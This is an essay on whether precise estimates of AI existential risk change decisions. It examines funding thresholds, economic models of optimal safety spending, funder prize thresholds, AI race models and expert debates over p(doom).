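The post's author, harsimony, found this surprising and asked whether Shulman would really rather know for certain that the risk was 10% than spend billions on lowering it. Harsimony would fund AI safety projects at any level of risk, and thought it would be more useful to know how far people can change that level.

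That answer works for a funder who can spend money only on AI safety. But governments also have to pay for hospitals, and most large donors could give to global health instead. Suppose a program would remove 1% of the AI risk, and the best other use of the same money is worth 0.0005V. The program is worth 0.01 × p × V, so it is the better use only if p is above 5%.

A funder's decision about whether to pay for the program therefore depends on whether the risk is 1% or 20%. The decision is the same at 20% and 70%, because the program would be worth 0.002V at 20% and 0.007V at 70%, both more than 0.0005V.

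To see whether Shulman's trade makes sense, suppose the funder thinks 1% and 20% are equally likely. The program is then worth 0.00105V on average, so the funder would choose it without further study. If the funder could learn the true figure first and switch to the alternative if it was 1%, the expected value would rise to 0.00125V, nearly a fifth more.

For someone with $10,000 to give, learning the figure is worth about as much as an extra $1,900 for the program. For governments with $100 billion to spend at the same rate of return, it is worth about $19 billion. So Shulman's trade is reasonable if the estimates would guide budgets that large. He asked for *broadly credible* estimates, a condition that harsimony's version of the trade left out. The condition matters because a figure that only Shulman believed would guide only the money he influences.

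It is much less clear that anyone could produce such estimates. People who have studied AI risk for years still disagree about it by a factor of 100 or more, and another careful report might just add another estimate without settling the disagreement.

### How precise does the estimate need to be?

The 5% threshold comes from dividing the value of the alternative by the share of the risk that the program removes. A more effective program has a lower threshold. The table keeps the alternative at 0.0005V:

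| Share of the risk that the program removes | It wins if the risk is above | Does it matter whether the risk is 1% or 20%? | Does it matter whether the risk is 20% or 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | No | No |
| 1% | 5% | Yes | No |
| 0.2% | 25% | No | Yes |
| 0.04% | Never | No | No |

A funder needs a precise estimate of the risk only if the plausible levels lie on both sides of the threshold for funding the program. Finding that threshold requires estimating how well the program works. Overestimating the program's effect by a factor of two leads to the same error as overestimating the risk by a factor of two, so it makes sense to study whichever is less certain.

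When challenged, harsimony moved toward a similar view and agreed that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" better described what doesn't matter. The commenter who had suggested that phrase added that people disagree even about the order of magnitude. They dispute whether the risk is nearer 1% or 0.1%, and whether it covers the next ten years or the next eighty.

Some programs have no threshold of this kind, because their value doesn't depend on the level of risk. If extra effort matters most when the risk is near 50%, a program could be better than the alternative at 50% but worse at 1% and 99%.

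### How much should a country spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) worked out a budget in detail. US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. On that basis, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's output per person. Removing even a 0.01% risk would be worth $1,000 per person, or roughly $340 billion for the whole country, so the limit on worthwhile spending can be high even when the risk is low.

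These sums assume that money can remove all the risk. Jones allows for the likelihood that it can't, and finds that at the best level of spending

spending on safety ÷ spending on everything else = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years for an average American. Even with an effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

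The full model's estimate is higher. In its baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. The model puts no value on future generations.

| What changes from the baseline | Best share of output to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
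| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1% | 0% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |

The level of risk matters a great deal here. By Jones's approximate formula, spending drops to zero at a risk of about a third of a percent. The superforecasters' 0.38% is barely above that, while the AI experts' 3% would justify spending more than a fifth of everything the country produces. (The comparison is rough, because their estimates run to 2100.)

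The effectiveness of spending matters about as much as the level of risk. The best level of spending also falls to zero if money can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks anywhere from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was low, hard to reduce, or both.

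The 1% in this model is the risk if nobody spends anything on reducing it. An overall probability already includes the expected benefit of safety work, so a government that used it instead would count that benefit before deciding whether to pay for the work, and would spend too little.

The level of risk matters more to governments than to people who care mainly about the very long future. If V includes trillions of future lives, p × V is enormous at almost any p. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base their policies on such a V, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They recommend standard cost-benefit analysis, which they think already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. V is smaller in that kind of analysis, so the difference between a 0.1% and a 3% risk can decide whether a program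 gets funded.

### Has anyone named a threshold?

A post about the timing of AGI had shown that people working on AI governance should act differently depending on whether they expect AGI before or after about 2030, but that they don't need a more exact date. After reading it, Mo Putera asked in *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* which actions depend on p(doom) in a similar way, and how precisely people have to estimate it for each one. harsimony's 1% was one possible answer, a single cut-off for all actions. Among the models of AI risk, Putera had found that only Froolow's offered funders concrete advice.

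The Future Fund, a major funder, had already published some thresholds in 2022, when Nick Beckstead announced the contest that Froolow entered. Beckstead estimated that if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by losing control of it. The fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. Beckstead said that changes of this size would have clearer consequences for the fund's work, and that better answers could change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

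This is good evidence that the level matters to large funders, but it isn't quite what Putera wanted, because the fund didn't explain in the announcement what it would have done differently at 7% or 35%. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund went bankrupt before the contest closed, so nobody found out. One reader of the announcement thought it would be much easier to change the fund's mind about tractability than about the risk. The reader wrote that moving the fund's risk estimate from 15% to 1.5% would be very hard, but moving its estimate of the cost of solving alignment by a factor of ten might not be, and both would have the same effect on the value of a grant.

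More recent thresholds apply to narrower risks. The AI Futures Project proposes limiting the existential risk that each leading AI company may create in a month, for example to 1%, as judged by outside assessors. A company that reached that limit every month would create a risk of about 11% over a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a regulator can guarantee both a limit on risk and a deadline for ending the delay only if it knows that safety research will progress fast enough. So even a rule based only on risk levels depends on how much difference extra work makes.

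*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) comes closer to the kind of statement Putera wanted. It models two countries racing to build superintelligence and calculates how high the risk must be before each would rather pause. Each country's threshold depends on whether it is ahead and whether its rival pauses. At some levels of risk, the leader would pause while the other country would keep racing to close the gap. At others, both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other would take advantage of a pause.

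The most exact thresholds concern whether to build advanced AI at all. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a world where the economy grows by 1.75% a year with one where AI raises growth to 30% but may kill everyone immediately. In the baseline, society should build the AI only if the risk is below 0.28%. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's well-being, the threshold is about 45%. If extra income loses its value faster than in the baseline, the threshold is about 0.001%. Two people who agree that the risk is 5% can therefore disagree about building the AI because they value great wealth differently.

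The level of risk still matters for deciding whether to go ahead with AI at all. Let W₁ be the value of the future if AI goes well and W₀ its value without AI. Going ahead is worth (1 − p) × W₁, where p is the risk if people go ahead, so it beats refusing only if p is below 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁. In a comparison of two safety programs that each lower the risk by a known amount, p cancels, as before. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that people alive today should often accept even a high risk. A patient deciding whether to have such an operation needs to know how dangerous it is, but one who has decided to have it and is choosing between two surgeons needs to know how much the risk differs between them.

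### One useful bit

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, regularly asks guests for their p(doom). He accepts that debating whether 30% or 70% was better would be a waste of time if everyone's answer were between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. Some object to giving a probability at all, and others give figures such as 0.1%. He thinks the answer provides about one bit of information, as much as the reply to a single yes-or-no question, and that this bit is important to have early in a conversation.

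*In partial defence of p(doom)* makes a similar case. Its author might ask someone who builds AI systems at a leading company for their p(doom), then explain the basic arguments for worrying if the answer is below 1%, or go straight to what a person in that job should do if it is 80%. The author thinks the number isn't very useful between people who already know the arguments, and that such people should discuss how the world might survive and how likely different events are if others happen first.

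The author assumes that people with an estimate below 1% probably don't know the arguments, which is sometimes true. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of the AI experts it surveyed had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament discussed the risk with AI experts and still put it below 1%. One participant found the discussions frustrating, but learned from them that the main disagreement was about whether AI would transform the world this century. This supports the post's other claim, that asking people what they believe is a good way to start finding out why.

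Shapira's main example is a debate he hosted about whether to ban superintelligence. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, supported a ban, and Dean Ball, who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, opposed it. Tegmark put the probability of losing control of AI at over 90%, and Ball put the probability that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Shapira thinks this difference largely explains why they disagree about a ban.

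The ceiling argument supports Ball. If the risk is 0.01%, perfect regulation could lower it by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Ball fears that licensing AI would greatly raise the chance of a new kind of tyranny, in which a small group controls the technology and most people have little power. If tyranny would be as bad as an AI takeover, raising its probability by a tenth of a point would do ten times as much harm as the regulation could prevent. If the risk is 90%, regulation that removed a tenth of it would lower it by nine points, and the same increase in the probability of tyranny would hardly matter.

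However, the numbers in this example are conditional on governments adding no further regulation, so they aren't overall probabilities. Shapira asked Ball to make that assumption, and Tegmark later explained that he had made it too. Tegmark is "actually quite optimistic", partly because he doesn't expect China's government to let anyone build a system that could overthrow it. If he and Ball had given averages over everything people might do, Tegmark's number would have been lower and would have explained less of their disagreement.

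### Does the number drive people's policies?

If Ball came to think the risk was 20% but kept his other beliefs, he would have a much stronger reason to regulate. But some of his objections would remain. He thinks regulators lock in the assumptions of their time, as when the US drug regulator tests medicines for their average effect on large groups, although modern treatments increasingly have to suit the individual patient. So he could still think a licensing agency was a poor way to reduce that risk.

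Ball's and Tegmark's estimates differ by a factor of about 9,000, but their views on some narrow rules are closer than that gap suggests. Ball imagined a law under which the Supreme Court votes on whether each new model is likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support it, but he wouldn't worry about the results, because he expects all nine justices to vote no. He worries more that a body with a vague mandate would block useful systems to protect jobs. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a new system won't overthrow the government.

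It is also hard to change the number without changing a belief behind it. Ball expects that if a model seemed able to overthrow the government, its developer would notice, hold it back and call the authorities. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, wouldn't have released it either if they had known. If Tegmark convinced Ball that companies can't recognize a dangerous model, Ball's estimate should rise, and he would have a reason to support independent testing. If his estimate rose because he thought thieves would steal a model, he would have more reason to support better security. The new number could be the same in both cases and would affect how much Ball was willing to give up for safety, but which measures he supported would depend on the belief that had changed.

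There is little survey evidence on whether people with higher estimates of existential risk want to spend money differently. The February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked about both, but its organizers published no direct comparison. They did compare each with the date by which people thought AGI was 50% likely. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), and with 59 people it could be due to chance. Respondents leaned toward spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI if they expected AGI by 2032, and less if they expected it later.

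The group's priorities don't simply follow its estimates of the risk. Its median estimate was 25%, but on average it leaned slightly toward spending less on misaligned AI. Its strongest preference was for more work to stop people from using AI to seize power, which 43 of 59 supported. Fifty-eight of them also chose up to three fields that most needed extra resources, and only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Someone can consistently hold all these views if they think misalignment is a large danger that already gets a large share of the money.

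A critic of the survey warned against reading too much into these preferences. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed total budget, where more for one danger meant less for another, while others may have voted for more of everything. The organizers had also circulated widely read memos before the meeting, and some of these urged more work on the danger of humans seizing power. The organizers replied that many attendees probably answered the survey before reading the memos.
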